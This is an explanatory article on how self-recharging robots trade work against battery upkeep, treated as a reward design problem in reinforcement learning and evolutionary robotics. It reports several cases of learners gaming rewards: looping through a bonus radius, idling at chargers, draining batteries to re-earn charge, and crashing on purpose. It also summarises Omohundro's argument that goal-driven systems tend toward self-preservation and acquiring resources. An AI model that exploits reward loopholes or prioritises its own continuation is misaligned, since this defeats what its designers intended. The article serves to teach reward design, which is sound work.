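# Self-recharging robots and energy upkeep as a reward design problem

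## How a robot's battery becomes a decision problem

A self-recharging robot is a mobile machine that finds an energy source and connects to it without human help, such as a vacuum cleaner that drives back to its dock. Its designer has to decide how it divides its time between doing its work and keeping its battery charged. If the robot learns its behaviour from rewards, the designer does this largely by choosing which events earn reward, and how much.

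A robot's work and its upkeep conflict because it usually cannot work while charging. Pfeifer and Scheier (2001) illustrate this in *Embodied Cognitive Science* with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. People keep drinking soda while it charges. If it charges for too long, so many cans pile up that it could not clear them even by spending all its remaining time collecting, which Pfeifer and Scheier call an irrecoverable deficit. Working for too long is a worse mistake. Ten unneeded minutes at the charger might leave a few more cans uncollected, but if the battery runs out before the robot reaches the charger (depletion, from here on), it collects no more cans unless somebody carries it back.

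The conflict between working and recharging arises only for robots that must store energy before they use it. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, exclude from the problem factory arms wired to the mains and solar robots that gather energy while they work.

### The first machines that recharged themselves

William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, showed two small wheeled robots called Elmer and Elsie to the press in December 1949. He had built these "tortoises" at home with Vivian Walter. Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, used archive papers to work out how they operated. Each tortoise had one photocell, two vacuum tubes that amplified its signal, and two relays that switched a driving motor and a steering motor. In the dark, the steering motor turned continuously and the tortoise wandered in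 loops. A moderate light closed one relay, which stopped the steering and sent the tortoise forward at full speed. A very bright light opened the other relay, which restarted the steering and made the tortoise veer away.

Recharging needed only a small addition to this design. Walter put a bright lamp and a battery charger in a hutch. A tortoise with a full battery drove towards the hutch and turned away when the light became too strong. As the battery ran down, the threshold for turning away shifted, so the tortoise was no longer repelled by the lamp and drove in. Contact with the charger disconnected the motors. Once the battery voltage had recovered, a relay reconnected them, the lamp was again too bright, and the tortoise left. The energy level affected behaviour only by moving a threshold in a circuit. Walter wrote in his operating notes, which Holland reprints, that this model cannot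 learn from experience.

It is hard to say how reliably any of this worked. A time-exposure photograph shows Elsie finding and entering the hutch. A BBC newsreel also shows Elsie driving straight to the hutch, but Holland concludes that somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering for that shot.

In the early 1960s, engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland built the Beast, a robot that plugged itself into ordinary wall sockets. Ronald McConnell, who worked on it as a student, recalls the project in *1962-5 – Hopkins Beast Autonomous Robot Mod II* (2008). The Beast had no computer. Its logic consisted of hand-built transistor gates, and the engineers programmed its main behaviour by moving cables on a patch panel. An arm felt along the corridor wall for something as wide as a socket's cover plate, then moved up and down to find the top and bottom edges.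 If the prongs did not go in, the arm tried again at the height that would suit an upside-down socket. If they went in but found no current, a circuit that the engineers named THWIT, for "The Hell With It", unplugged the robot and made it move on.

This looked intelligent to visitors, but the magazine report *A Visit With Mod II* (1964) called the machine's ability to learn "more apparent than real", although some circuits briefly stored what had just happened. Its batteries lasted about three hours, and its longest run, with many recharges, was a little over 40 hours. The Beast spent 1,669 of its 1,929 logged running hours charging, or 87%.

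That figure would be dismal for a cleaning robot, but it hardly mattered for the Beast, which had no work to do. Elizabeth Hall (1964), in *Machine 'Thinks' for Itself*, reported that its sole purpose was to survive. Walter's tortoises had no job beyond their own upkeep either, so an hour spent charging took no time away from other work for any of these robots.

### Toda's Fungus-Eater

In 1962 the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda published a thought experiment about the Fungus-Eater, a robot that collects uranium ore on a distant planet and runs on wild fungi. He wanted psychologists to study whole creatures that have to plan, rather than isolated faculties such as memory. Robot builders later adopted the Fungus-Eater as their own problem.

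In *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game*, Toda and Miyamae (1967) give the robot only one goal, which is to collect ore. Fungus is just a means to that goal. Survival is not part of the goal, and the robot would starve early if that produced more ore in total. It may look greedy for fungus to an observer, but only because eating is often a good way to get more ore. Their robot has no employer, but later writers added one. Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, describes a version by Pfeifer in which the robot loses its job if its collection rate falls below a level its owner sets.

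The simplest version of the game shows when the robot should refuel. The robot moves along a chain of steps, each of which burns one unit of fuel. With probability *p*, a step offers a fungus on one path and a piece of ore on the other, and the robot can take only one. A fungus holds *a* units of fuel. Taking it means giving up one piece of ore now for *a* more steps, each of which offers ore with probability *p*, so the fungus is worth *p* × *a* pieces of ore later, on average. If *p* × *a* is less than one, the robot should ignore fungi and collect ore until it runs out of fuel and stops for good.

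Toda and Miyamae tried this on students at Hokkaido University. In one group of 24, p was 0.3 and a was 3, so their product was 0.9 and the best plan was never to eat, but the students kept eating. Toda and Miyamae did not blame them, since the best plan also meant dropping out early and watching everyone else play.

If p × a is greater than one and the game never ends, the formal answer is to eat forever and then dig forever, which is absurd. Wawerla attributes part of the problem to the robot's unlimited fuel store, which no physical robot has. Toda and Miyamae avoid the problem by letting the game end at random, continuing after each step with probability q. A robot on its last unit of fuel can then take one piece of ore and starve, or take the fungus and expect p × (q + q² + … + qᵃ) pieces later. With p = 0.5 and a = 3, the fungus is the better choice only if q is above roughly 0.81.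 So the less likely the game is to continue, the less effort the robot should put into staying charged. When eating is worthwhile and q is constant, the best rule is to eat at or below a critical fuel level and dig above it. Many of the students seem to have settled on a rule of this kind, switching at around five units of fuel.

### The same problem in terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour brings the most reward. At each moment, the can-collecting robot is in some state, meaning everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as its position and the cans nearby. It takes an action, such as driving forward or docking, and receives a reward, a number the designer has attached to events, say 1 for each can and 0 for everything else. A policy is the rule that picks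 an action in each state, and learning means improving the policy.

The robot should not simply grab the largest immediate reward, because a good action now may pay off only later. Learning methods therefore aim at the discounted sum of rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with one now. The value of a state is the sum the robot can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy. Toda and Miyamae's q has the same mathematical effect as γ, because the chance that a reward never arrives lowers its expected value just as discounting does.

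The choice of discount factor γ matters a great deal for a robot with a battery. A can collected 100 steps from now is worth 0.37 of a can collected now if γ = 0.99, but less than a ten-thousandth if γ = 0.9. If the designer rewards only can collection (a pure task reward), charging has value only through the cans it makes possible later, and a low γ can make that value negligible.

Wawerla raises the more practical worry that a robot has to spend time at low charge to learn what happens there, and one error at low charge ends its working life. He concludes that trial and error is unsuitable within the lifetime of a single robot. Simulation removes most of this danger because a depleted robot starts a new episode, but a policy learned in simulation still has to work on a physical battery.

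### The energy equation

The battery itself adds one line of arithmetic. Write E(t) for the energy level at step t, on a scale from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). Then

E(t+1) = E(t) − use + charge

where "use" is the energy the robot spends during the step and "charge" is what it takes in. E cannot rise above 1. If it reaches 0 away from a charger, the robot has depleted its battery and earns no further reward.

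Suppose that working uses 0.01 of a full battery per step and charging adds 0.05. A full battery then lasts 100 steps and takes 20 steps to refill, so the robot can work for at most 100 steps in every 120, or 83% of the time. In general, the share of time spent working cannot exceed charging rate ÷ (charging rate + usage rate), and travel to and from the charger lowers it further. The Beast's log implies that it spent more than six hours at the socket for each hour of roaming. That seems inconsistent with a three-hour battery and the 40-minute recharge time quoted to one visiting journalist. Perhaps the log includes long periods when the Beast stayed plugged in with a full battery.

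The energy level has to be part of the state that the robot observes. If the can robot has a can just ahead and the charger 20 steps behind, it should take the can at E = 0.9 but turn round at E = 0.21. If it cannot read its battery, the two situations look identical, and a policy that maps observations to actions has to treat them alike. The robot will either deplete its battery or return to the charger too early.

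*Optimal Strategies and Human Behavior in Fungus-Eater Game 4* (Nakahara and Toda, 1964) analyses a version of the Fungus-Eater game with a fixed number of steps, in which fungus and ore appear independently. Suppose each step offers a fungus with probability 0.4 and ore with probability 0.5, and a fungus holds three units of fuel. The robot has six steps left and sees both a fungus and ore.

| Fuel left | Expected ore if it takes the fungus | Expected ore if it takes the ore | Better choice |
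|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 2.30 | 2.00 | fungus |
| 3 units | 2.50 | 2.64 | ore |

The scene and the time remaining are the same in both rows. One unit of fuel reverses the decision.

A robot without a battery gauge can estimate its energy level by tracking the time since its last charge. Wawerla and Vaughan describe this as usually easier to build and less accurate than a gauge, since the estimate is only as good as the designer's model of the battery.

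### Self-sufficiency and instrumental goals

A robot is self-sufficient if it can obtain over time at least as much energy as it uses. In the equation, "charge" must on average be at least as large as "use", and E must never reach zero. Pfeifer and Scheier also include the robot's work in their definition. Their self-sufficient robot avoids irrecoverable deficits of every kind, so a robot that stays charged but lets more cans pile up in the office than it can ever clear is not self-sufficient.

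Self-sufficiency is easy to confuse with autonomy, which concerns who controls the robot. Wawerla illustrates the difference with the Mars Exploration Rovers, which gathered their own solar energy but moved only when mission control told them to.

For a robot with a job, charge is an instrumental goal, one it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Stephen Omohundro generalised the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced systems with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers counteract the tendency, because a system achieves less of its goal if it stops running or lacks resources. The Fungus-Eater already contained a small version of that argument and a limit on it. When p × a is below one, eating does not help the robot collect ore, so it loses that reason to stay alive.

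### Where the designer can put energy

A designer who wants a robot to keep itself charged can write energy into the problem in four places, and can combine them.

- In the world only. The battery drains and depletion stops the robot, but the reward covers nothing except the work. Any charging has to come from the robot learning that an empty battery earns no cans.
- In the reward. The designer pays the robot for charging or for holding charge, or fines it for depletion. This gives the learner a much more direct signal, and it also gives the robot something to collect other than cans.
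- In a constraint. The energy level must satisfy some condition, such as staying above 0.2, whatever the task reward. No number of cans can buy an exception.
- In selection. The designer runs many controllers and lets those that keep their robots charged leave more copies. Energy then decides which controllers persist, even if no reward ever mentions it. The Cyber Rodent project, in which Kenji Doya's group in Japan built small robots that hunted for battery packs, used both reward and selection.

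None of the four determines when a robot should stop work to charge. That depends on the whole work–refuel cycle of working, travelling, charging and returning, which the biologist David McFarland studied in animals and robots.

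## Recharging learned from the task reward alone

A designer can leave energy out of the reward. Sutton and Barto (2018) argue more generally, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, that the reward should specify what the learner is to achieve and leave it to find out how. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces but lose the game. Charging bonuses, covered in the next section, carry a similar risk.

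Arithmetic helps determine whether a robot rewarded only for its work should ever recharge itself. Sutton and Barto's chapter contains an example small enough to solve by hand.

### The can-collecting robot

Their robot collects soda cans in an office and chooses its actions based only on whether its battery is High or Low. In either state it can search for cans, or stand still and wait for people to bring them, which uses no energy in this model. When the battery is Low, it can also drive home and recharge, which takes one period and collects no cans.

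A search that starts on High leaves the battery High with probability α and otherwise lowers it to Low. A search that starts on Low leaves the battery Low with probability β and otherwise drains it completely, and somebody has to rescue the robot. The robot then scores −3 for that period, collects no cans, and begins the next period with a High battery.

Sutton and Barto leave the remaining quantities as symbols. Suppose that α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, that a period of searching brings in 2 cans on average, and that a period of waiting brings in 1. Let H and L be the values of the High and Low states under the best policy. Each must equal the value of the best action available there, a condition known as the Bellman optimality equation. H is the larger of

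- search: 2 + γ(0.8H + 0.2L)
- wait: 1 + γH

and L is the largest of

- search: 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 + γ(0.4H + 0.6L)
- wait: 1 + γL
- recharge: γH

Recharging earns nothing itself, so all of its value comes from H.

Take γ = 0.9 and guess that the best policy is to search on High and recharge on Low. Then L = 0.9H, and substituting this into the first equation gives H = 2 + 0.72H + 0.162H. So H = 2 ÷ 0.118, or about 16.95, and L is about 15.25. To check the guess, put these values into every action:

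| Battery | Search | Wait | Recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16.95 | 16.25 | not available |
| Low | 14.34 | 14.73 | 15.25 |

No other action does better in either state, so the guess was right. The robot recharges although recharging pays nothing.

### What depletion has to cost

The robot's best policy on Low depends on the size of the penalty for a rescue, which is 3 here. If the penalty is c instead, searching on Low is worth 1.2 − 0.4c + 14.34, because the robot still finds its 2 cans six times in ten. That exceeds 15.25 whenever c is below about 0.71, or less than three quarters of the reward for one can. The robot should then keep searching on Low until it runs flat, because a rescue by the office staff leaves it with a full battery and so is another way of charging.

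Farsang and Szegletes (2021), in *Importance of Environment Design in Reinforcement Learning*, solved the example exactly with other numbers and found the same kind of switch. With α = 0.3, β = 0.6, one can collected per search and none for waiting, the best action on Low changed from recharging to searching when the rescue penalty fell below about 0.67. The algebra above gives the same threshold.

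Strictly speaking, Sutton and Barto's robot does not rely on task reward alone, since the −3 is a penalty for depletion. Without the penalty, it stops recharging itself, but only because someone always rescues it. If nobody did, and depletion carried no penalty but permanently stopped the robot, searching on Low would be worth 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 15.25, or about 9.4, far below the 15.25 for recharging. The loss of future cans would then deter the robot at least as well as the penalty did. A pure task reward can therefore be enough to make recharging worthwhile, provided that depletion really stops the robot from earning reward.

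### What discounting does to charging

With γ lowered to 0.5 and the penalty restored to 3, a robot that waits forever on Low collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which sums to 2. The value of High is then H = 2 + 0.5(0.8H + 0.2 × 2), so H = 2.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.67. Recharging on Low is worth half of that, 1.83, and searching on Low is worth 1.33, so waiting is the best choice. The robot searches until its battery first reads Low, then waits forever and never recharges, even though its charger works.

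This is a poor plan over the long run. A search phase that starts on High lasts five periods on average and brings in 10 cans, and recharging takes a sixth period, so the robot could average 1.67 cans per period instead of 1. The robot misses out because recharging means giving up one can immediately, and the gain comes later.

Recharging beats waiting only when γ is above about 0.56. If the robot searches on High and recharges on Low, H = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8γ − 0.2γ²), and the denominator factorises into (1 − γ)(1 + 0.2γ). Recharging is worth γH, and waiting for ever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − γ). Setting the two equal and cancelling (1 − γ) gives 2γ = 1 + 0.2γ, so the crossover is at γ = 1 ÷ 1.8.

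Few designers would choose a discount factor as low as 0.56, but the same problem can arise at higher values if recharging takes longer than the single period in this example. Suppose it took three periods, whether the robot drove home or somebody carried it there. At γ = 0.9, recharging on Low would then be worth about 9.8 and waiting forever would be worth 10, so the robot would again stop for good, even though the working cycle would still average 1.25 cans per period. The robot's choice depends on the discount over the whole trip to the charger and back to work. A γ of 0.9 may therefore be fine for a robot that makes one decision an hour but much too low for one that makes three a second.

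All of this also assumes that someone has worked out the best policy from known probabilities. A real robot has to find the charger and learn what it does.

### Evolving the return to a charger

Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada (1996), in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, showed that recharging can emerge from the task reward alone on a physical robot. They used artificial evolution. A computer tested a population of 100 neural networks on the robot one after another, copied the better ones more often, and made random changes to the copies. No network learned while it controlled the robot. Each network was a list of 102 numbers giving its connection strengths and unit thresholds.

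The robot was a Khepera, a two-wheeled disc 5.5 cm across. It drove around a walled arena of 40 by 45 cm in a dark room. A small tower of lamps stood in one corner, and a black patch on the floor beneath it, with a radius of about 8 cm, served as the charger. The network received twelve inputs: eight proximity sensors, two light sensors, a sensor under the robot that detected the black floor, and the energy level. These fed five hidden units, which drove the two wheels. The hidden units had recurrent connections, which carry activity from one step to the next.

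Both the battery and the charger were simulated. A full battery lasted 50 steps, about 20 seconds, and touching the black patch refilled it instantly. The robot's built-in battery ran for 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge. Floreano and Mondada estimated that the experiment would have taken about six years with real charging. Each network started with a full battery and controlled the robot until the battery ran out, or for at most 150 steps.

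The fitness of a network, the score that decided how many copies it left, was the sum over its life of

Φ = V(1 − i)

divided by 150. V is the average speed of the two wheels and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, both on a scale from 0 to 1. So the robot scored by keeping its wheels turning fast, away from walls. Neither the charger nor the battery appears in the formula. A robot could do respectably by spinning on the spot in the middle of the arena, but it would run out of energy after 50 steps and forfeit the other two thirds of its possible score. To keep moving for all 150 steps it had to recharge at least twice, as Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, point out.

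Floreano and Mondada switched the score off whenever the robot was on the black patch where it charged. They add that this made little difference, because the patch was so small and so close to the walls that the formula gave values near zero there anyway. Floreano and Keller later wrote that the robot gained a small amount of fitness at the charger, which doesn't match the original description. In both accounts, the robot scored less while charging than it would have almost anywhere else.

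### What the evolved robot did

The experiment ran for 240 generations over ten days, and people intervened only to replace blown bulbs. Fitness rose throughout. In roughly the last 90 generations, the best robots lived longer and spent less time on the charger.

The best robot of the last generation left the charger at once, crossed the arena at nearly full speed, and returned when its energy level was down to about 0.1, about five steps before running out. It then turned round and left again. Its routes varied, but once it had found the charger it returned repeatedly. From a few starting points it missed the charger on its first attempt, mostly by a few millimetres and at worst by 3 cm. It could reach the charger from those points if it was already moving, because its recurrent connections made its response depend on what it had just been doing.

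Floreano and Mondada tested whether the energy level controlled the route. They placed the robot at four points equally far from the charger, once with a full battery and once with an energy level of 0.12, enough for six steps. It avoided the charger when the battery was full and drove straight there when it was nearly empty. When they switched off the lamps, the robot drove almost normally at first, then circled in the middle of the arena for its last 18 steps, probably searching for the light. They inferred from this that it normally began to plan its return at about a third of a full charge, before its last turn at a wall.

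They also looked inside the network and found that one hidden unit, which they labelled h4, showed little activity for most of a run, then became steadily more active from when the battery reached the critical level until the robot arrived at the charger. They then held the robot still at regularly spaced points around the arena and recorded the same unit. Its activity varied smoothly with position, and when the robot faced away from the lamps, the pattern was oriented towards the charging corner. The pattern was quite different when the robot faced the lamps, so the unit's activity also depended on the direction the robot faced. Floreano and Mondada call this an internal map and compare it to the cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular place.

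The comparison is suggestive, but the evidence is correlational. The energy level hardly changed the map when the robot was held still. The paper describes cutting only the recurrent connections, all at once, after which the robot could not navigate properly at all. The behavioural tests provide much stronger evidence than the map does that the robot combined its position with its remaining energy.

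A repeat with different starting weights reached a similar level in 150 generations. When the arena had small round obstacles from the start, the robots never learned to reach the charger regularly. Floreano and Mondada then added the obstacles only after the robots had learned to find the charger, and ran evolution for almost 1,000 hours. The best robots still reached the charger from only a few starting positions.

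### Moving the light, disabling the charger

Floreano's follow-up, *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, reports what the same best robot did when its surroundings changed. On its usual runs, it reached the charger with about 2% of its energy left, enough for one more step. That is a very small margin for a physical machine, but the fitness formula did not reward keeping a reserve, and every extra visit to the charger took time away from driving.

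Floreano then stopped the charger from working. The robot drove to the black patch as usual and explored it until its battery was empty. When he moved the lamps to another corner and left the charger where it was, the robot went to the lamps and searched around them until its battery ran out. It had evolved a response to low charge that worked in one room, where the light marked the charger. It could not work out where else to find energy, or give up on a dead charger and use its last steps to earn fitness elsewhere.

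Although the individual robot could not recover, the population did so through further evolution. Floreano moved the lamps to each of the other three corners in turn and continued evolution from generation 240. It took at most 20 more generations to produce a robot as good as the original. With the lamps in the corner opposite the charger, the best robots recovered almost immediately, perhaps because changing a few connections was enough to reverse the direction of travel. When Floreano returned one of the adapted populations to the original room, its performance barely dropped.

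He attributes the quick recovery to variety. At generation 240 the population still contained robots that were mediocre in the old room and happened to suit the new one. After another 80 generations that variety had shrunk, and average performance no longer improved when he moved the population back. So this way of coping with a moved charger may well work only a limited number of times, and it requires a supply of robots whose failure is acceptable.

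### When charging takes time

Instant charging makes the problem easier than it is for any physical robot, because a robot that crosses the black patch by chance gets a full battery without waiting. Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003), in *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, removed this advantage in a simulated version of the experiment. The robot's battery lasted 285 steps and took 100 steps on the charging area to refill, so the robot could spend at most 74% of its time away from the charger. They also removed the floor sensor's cue, so only a light marked the charging area, and they moved the area to a random position at the start of each trial. As before, the robot scored for speed (here only forward speed) and scored nothing while on the charging area.

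They compared networks that controlled the robot directly with "supervisor" networks, which at each step picked one of four previously evolved behaviours: avoiding obstacles, following light, stopping, and sweeping the area. Some versions set wheel speeds, as Floreano and Mondada's network did. Others, the symbolic controllers of the title, chose between named actions such as going forward or turning left.

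| Controller | Average best fitness over 10 runs | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, symbolic actions | 6442 | 28 |
| Direct, wheel speeds | 6044 | 316 |
| Direct, symbolic actions | 5902 | 122 |
| Supervisor, wheel speeds | 5845 | 27 |

Godzik and colleagues estimate that a robot scoring above 6400 could keep running indefinitely. The symbolic supervisors explored until the battery was low, headed for the light, and stayed on the charging area until the battery was nearly full. Most of the direct controllers instead stayed near the charging area and wandered into it at random.

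Staying near the charger is a sensible response to this reward, though, because the formula rewards speed regardless of where the robot goes. A robot that drives in circles beside the charger scores about as well as one that tours the arena. If the designer wanted the robot to explore the whole arena, the fault is in the task reward, and changing how energy is handled would not fix it. The same formula had already failed in a simpler way when Godzik and colleagues first evolved obstacle avoidance. Half of the symbolic runs learned to shuttle rapidly forwards and backwards on the spot, which scored perfectly because the simulated robot had no inertia. Godzik and colleagues then rewarded only forward movement.

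The two habits held up differently when conditions changed. In an arena three times as large, the direct wheel-speed controllers lost only a few percent of their fitness, since they rarely went far from the charger. The symbolic supervisors lost about 12.5%, because they explored and failed to turn back in time. About 100 more generations of evolution recovered only half of that loss, although symbolic supervisors that evolved in the large arena from the start did well there. When charging took twice as long, the symbolic supervisors did better, because they stayed on the charging area until they were fully charged. The direct wheel-speed controllers never stopped there, and all of them ran out of energy. None of the robots that had evolved in an empty arena could reach the charger when an obstacle stood in the way.

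This is a clear improvement on the original robot, but the supervisors had a good deal of help. They started with a behaviour for stopping, and it is hard for a network scored on speed to discover by chance that it should stay on a charger. They used this help less than expected. They almost never called the light-following behaviour, which was slow. Instead, they used "stop", which in practice made the robot spin on the spot, to turn towards the light, and then drove there with obstacle avoidance.

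### Why some learners never recharge

*Learning to Recharge* (Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2023) best shows how learning from task reward fails. It used reinforcement learning to train a simulated drone to pass its camera over target areas on a map. A full battery lasted 100 steps, and a mission needed several flights. The drone earned 0.01 for each newly covered cell and lost 0.02 for every step it took. Charging earned nothing, and each step spent charging carried the same penalty. In one set of tests, the drone also lost 5 points and the episode ended if it broke a rule, for instance by entering a no-fly zone or emptying its battery in the air.

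When Theile and colleagues left every action open to three drones, none learned to recharge. One flew out, covered what it could on a single charge and never came back. The other two never took off. The researchers then blocked impossible actions and moves into no-fly zones, which left depletion as the only way to crash. Drones trained this way learned to recharge and completed 90 to 95% of missions, but they still ran out of power in the rest after 120 million training steps. Only a rule against flying too far to return on the remaining charge prevented depletion altogether. A later section covers such energy constraints.

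Learning to recharge this way is difficult partly because the learner has to look far enough ahead to take depletion and its consequences into account. With a battery that lasts 100 steps, even γ = 0.99 heavily discounts the reward the drone could collect on its next charge. Floreano and Mondada's robots avoided this problem because their fitness was an undiscounted sum over 150 steps and the battery ran out after 50. A network that failed to recharge therefore lost all the fitness it could have gained in the remaining 100 steps.

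Raising γ only partly solves the problem. When Theile and colleagues trained drones with a constant γ of 0.999 or 1, the drones took much longer to learn the task than with 0.99. The best compromise was to start at 0.99 and raise γ during training, which ended with shorter missions than a constant 0.99. But for drones that could still run flat, the rising γ made results worse, because it increased the total weight of future step penalties. At γ = 0.99, the step penalties of an endless flight add up to at most 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2, less than the 5-point penalty for crashing. At γ = 0.999, they add up to as much as 20, so a drone that has not yet learned to finish its mission does best to crash at once. A higher γ helps the can-collecting robot because it has cans to collect later, but it gives a learner that faces mostly penalties more reason to let its battery run out.

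The robot also has to reach the charger by accident before it can learn that reaching it is worthwhile. Floreano and Mondada made such accidents likely. Their black patch covered about 3% of a very small floor, and touching it once gave the robot up to 50 more steps of scoring. The obstacles probably hurt because they made lucky first visits rarer, and selection has no basis for preferring one robot that never arrives over another. Theile's drones began each mission parked where they could charge, so they only had to learn that returning was worthwhile. A designer who can't make accidental visits likely or start the robot at the charger has a strong reason to reward charging directly, or to let evolution find a reward that does so, as in the Cyber Rodent project.

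Finally, the robot must be able to observe its energy level, as the Khepera could. Theile and colleagues found that even this may not be enough. A drone that takes off, covers nothing new, lands where it started and recharges is back in the situation it began in. If its policy always picks the same action in the same situation, it will repeat the trip forever, as some of their drones did. Adding a fading record of recent positions to the drone's observations raised the share of missions completed under such a policy from 95.5% to 98.9% on the maps used in training. Adding a layer of random numbers instead raised it to 99.7%, though those drones took longer routes. The drones apparently only needed some difference in their observations after each recharge to break out of the loop.

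## Rewards that pay for energy directly

An energy reward rewards charging from the first time it happens, so the robot does not have to discover through its work that charge is useful. But this reward keeps competing with the task reward long after the robot has learned where the charger is. Its form strongly affects how badly it competes.

### A bonus for charging

The simplest energy reward is a fixed bonus c for every period the robot spends charging:

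reward = cans collected + c (if charging)

In this example, the can-collecting robot keeps its earlier numbers but can use the charger on High as well as on Low. A small bonus for recharging can make up for a low discount factor. At γ = 0.5, the robot's best choice on Low was to wait forever, because waiting was worth 2 and recharging only 1.83. A bonus above about 0.17 makes recharging worth more than waiting, so the robot goes back to alternating between searching and recharging.

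A large enough bonus for charging makes the robot stop searching for cans. When its battery is High, it can earn 2 cans per period by searching or c per period by sitting at the charger. If c exceeds 2, its best policy is to stay at the charger forever, whatever the value of γ. With c = 3 and γ = 0.9, staying there is worth 30, while searching on High and recharging on Low is worth 21.5.

Rewarding the robot only for charge that enters the battery stops a full robot from earning by staying at the charger, but it also gives the robot a reason to get rid of charge. Suppose the robot could drain its battery from High to Low in one period by driving in circles. Alternating between draining and charging would earn an average of c/2 per period, while the normal cycle of five periods of searching and one of charging earns (10 + c)/6, so draining would earn more whenever c is above 5.

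Rewarding each visit to the charger has a similar flaw. Suppose each docking earns a reward of c, and the robot has to leave before it can earn another. If c is above 2, the robot maximizes its reward by alternating one period of searching with one of docking, regardless of its battery level. It would then search half the time instead of five sixths of it.

Learners find loopholes like this. *OVRL-V2* (2023) describes a simulated robot that had to navigate to a goal and earned a bonus for turning towards it, but only within a certain radius of it. The trained robot repeatedly entered and left that radius to collect the bonus. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point (Klassen, 2016, *Policy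 invariance under reward transformations*).

### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle's reward failed because a round trip made a profit. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add a reward without creating such profits. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. Whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra

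F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its task reward. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much.

To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra rewards along any path, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential except the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's total reward changes by this same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward without this form can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the problem.

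For the can robot, let Φ be 10 on High and 0 on Low. Recharging on Low now earns a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than four times the reward for a period of searching. The robot still goes back to work, because each further period on High reduces its reward by 10 − 9 = 1, and dropping to Low reduces it by 10. The table gives the values from High at γ = 0.9.

| Energy reward | Search on High, recharge on Low | Stay at the charger for ever |
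|---|---|---|
| None | 16.95 | 0 |
| 3 per charging period | 21.53 | 30 |
| Shaping, with Φ(High) = 10 | 6.95 | −10 |

Shaping has lowered both values by exactly 10.

The guarantee also means that shaping cannot change the best policy, even when that policy is bad. At γ = 0.5 the robot's best plan is still to wait forever on Low, whatever potentials the designer picks, whereas the crude bonus of 0.17 did change the best plan. Shaping suits a robot that would benefit from recharging but has not yet discovered this. If the discount factor makes recharging a poor choice, the designer has to change the discount factor or accept a reward that alters the best policy.

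A good potential estimates how much future reward each state is worth. Klassen notes that if Φ equalled the true value of every state, the values left to learn would all be zero. For the can robot, the true values were 16.95 with a High battery and 15.25 with a Low one, a difference of only 1.7 cans. The potential can also guide a robot towards a charger it has not found yet. One of Ng and colleagues' test problems was a grid where 80% of attempted moves succeeded. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps left, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

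The cancellation fails if depletion ends the episode partway. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the potential must be zero in any state that ends the episode. Suppose the potential is 10 beside the charger and the designer forgets to set it to zero for an empty battery. A robot that runs flat beside the charger then keeps a bonus that should have been subtracted, and running flat there may become its best plan. A potential proportional to the energy level avoids this mistake because it is zero when the battery is empty.

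### A reward for the energy level

Another option is to pay the robot for the charge it holds:

reward = cans collected + w × E

where E is the energy level and w is a weight. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) suggests something like this for a humanoid robot, whose reward would combine rewards and punishments from teachers with a measure of its own "well-being", for instance one proportional to its battery level.

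Rewarding the robot for stored energy encourages it to keep its battery full rather than to recharge when necessary. Suppose the can-collecting robot receives a reward of w for each period it starts on High. If w is above about 4.6, its best policy is to wait on High forever, since waiting uses no energy and it never needs the charger again. A physical robot uses some power even when idle, so it would more likely sit on its dock.

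The threshold is higher than the charging bonus's threshold of 2 cans because a working robot spends five periods out of six on High, so it collects most of the level reward too. The level reward therefore does less harm when work drains the battery slowly than when the robot has to run its battery down to do anything useful.

### A reward for the energy balance

Energy balance is income minus use:

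reward = cans collected + e × (charge gained − charge spent)

The penalty for using charge and the reward for restoring it cancel over a complete cycle, which makes the scheme hard to exploit. If the can robot loses e when its battery drops from High to Low and gains e when it recharges, then at γ = 0.9 it keeps working until e reaches 41 cans, when waiting on High becomes the better choice. At γ = 0.5, any e between 0.2 and 9 restores the normal cycle of searching and recharging.

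This is potential-based shaping with e × E as the potential, except that it lacks the γ in front of Φ(s′). Without the γ, each step includes a small reward for the battery's level, equal to (1 − γ) × e × E. The energy balance therefore still favours a full battery, but only weakly when γ is close to 1.

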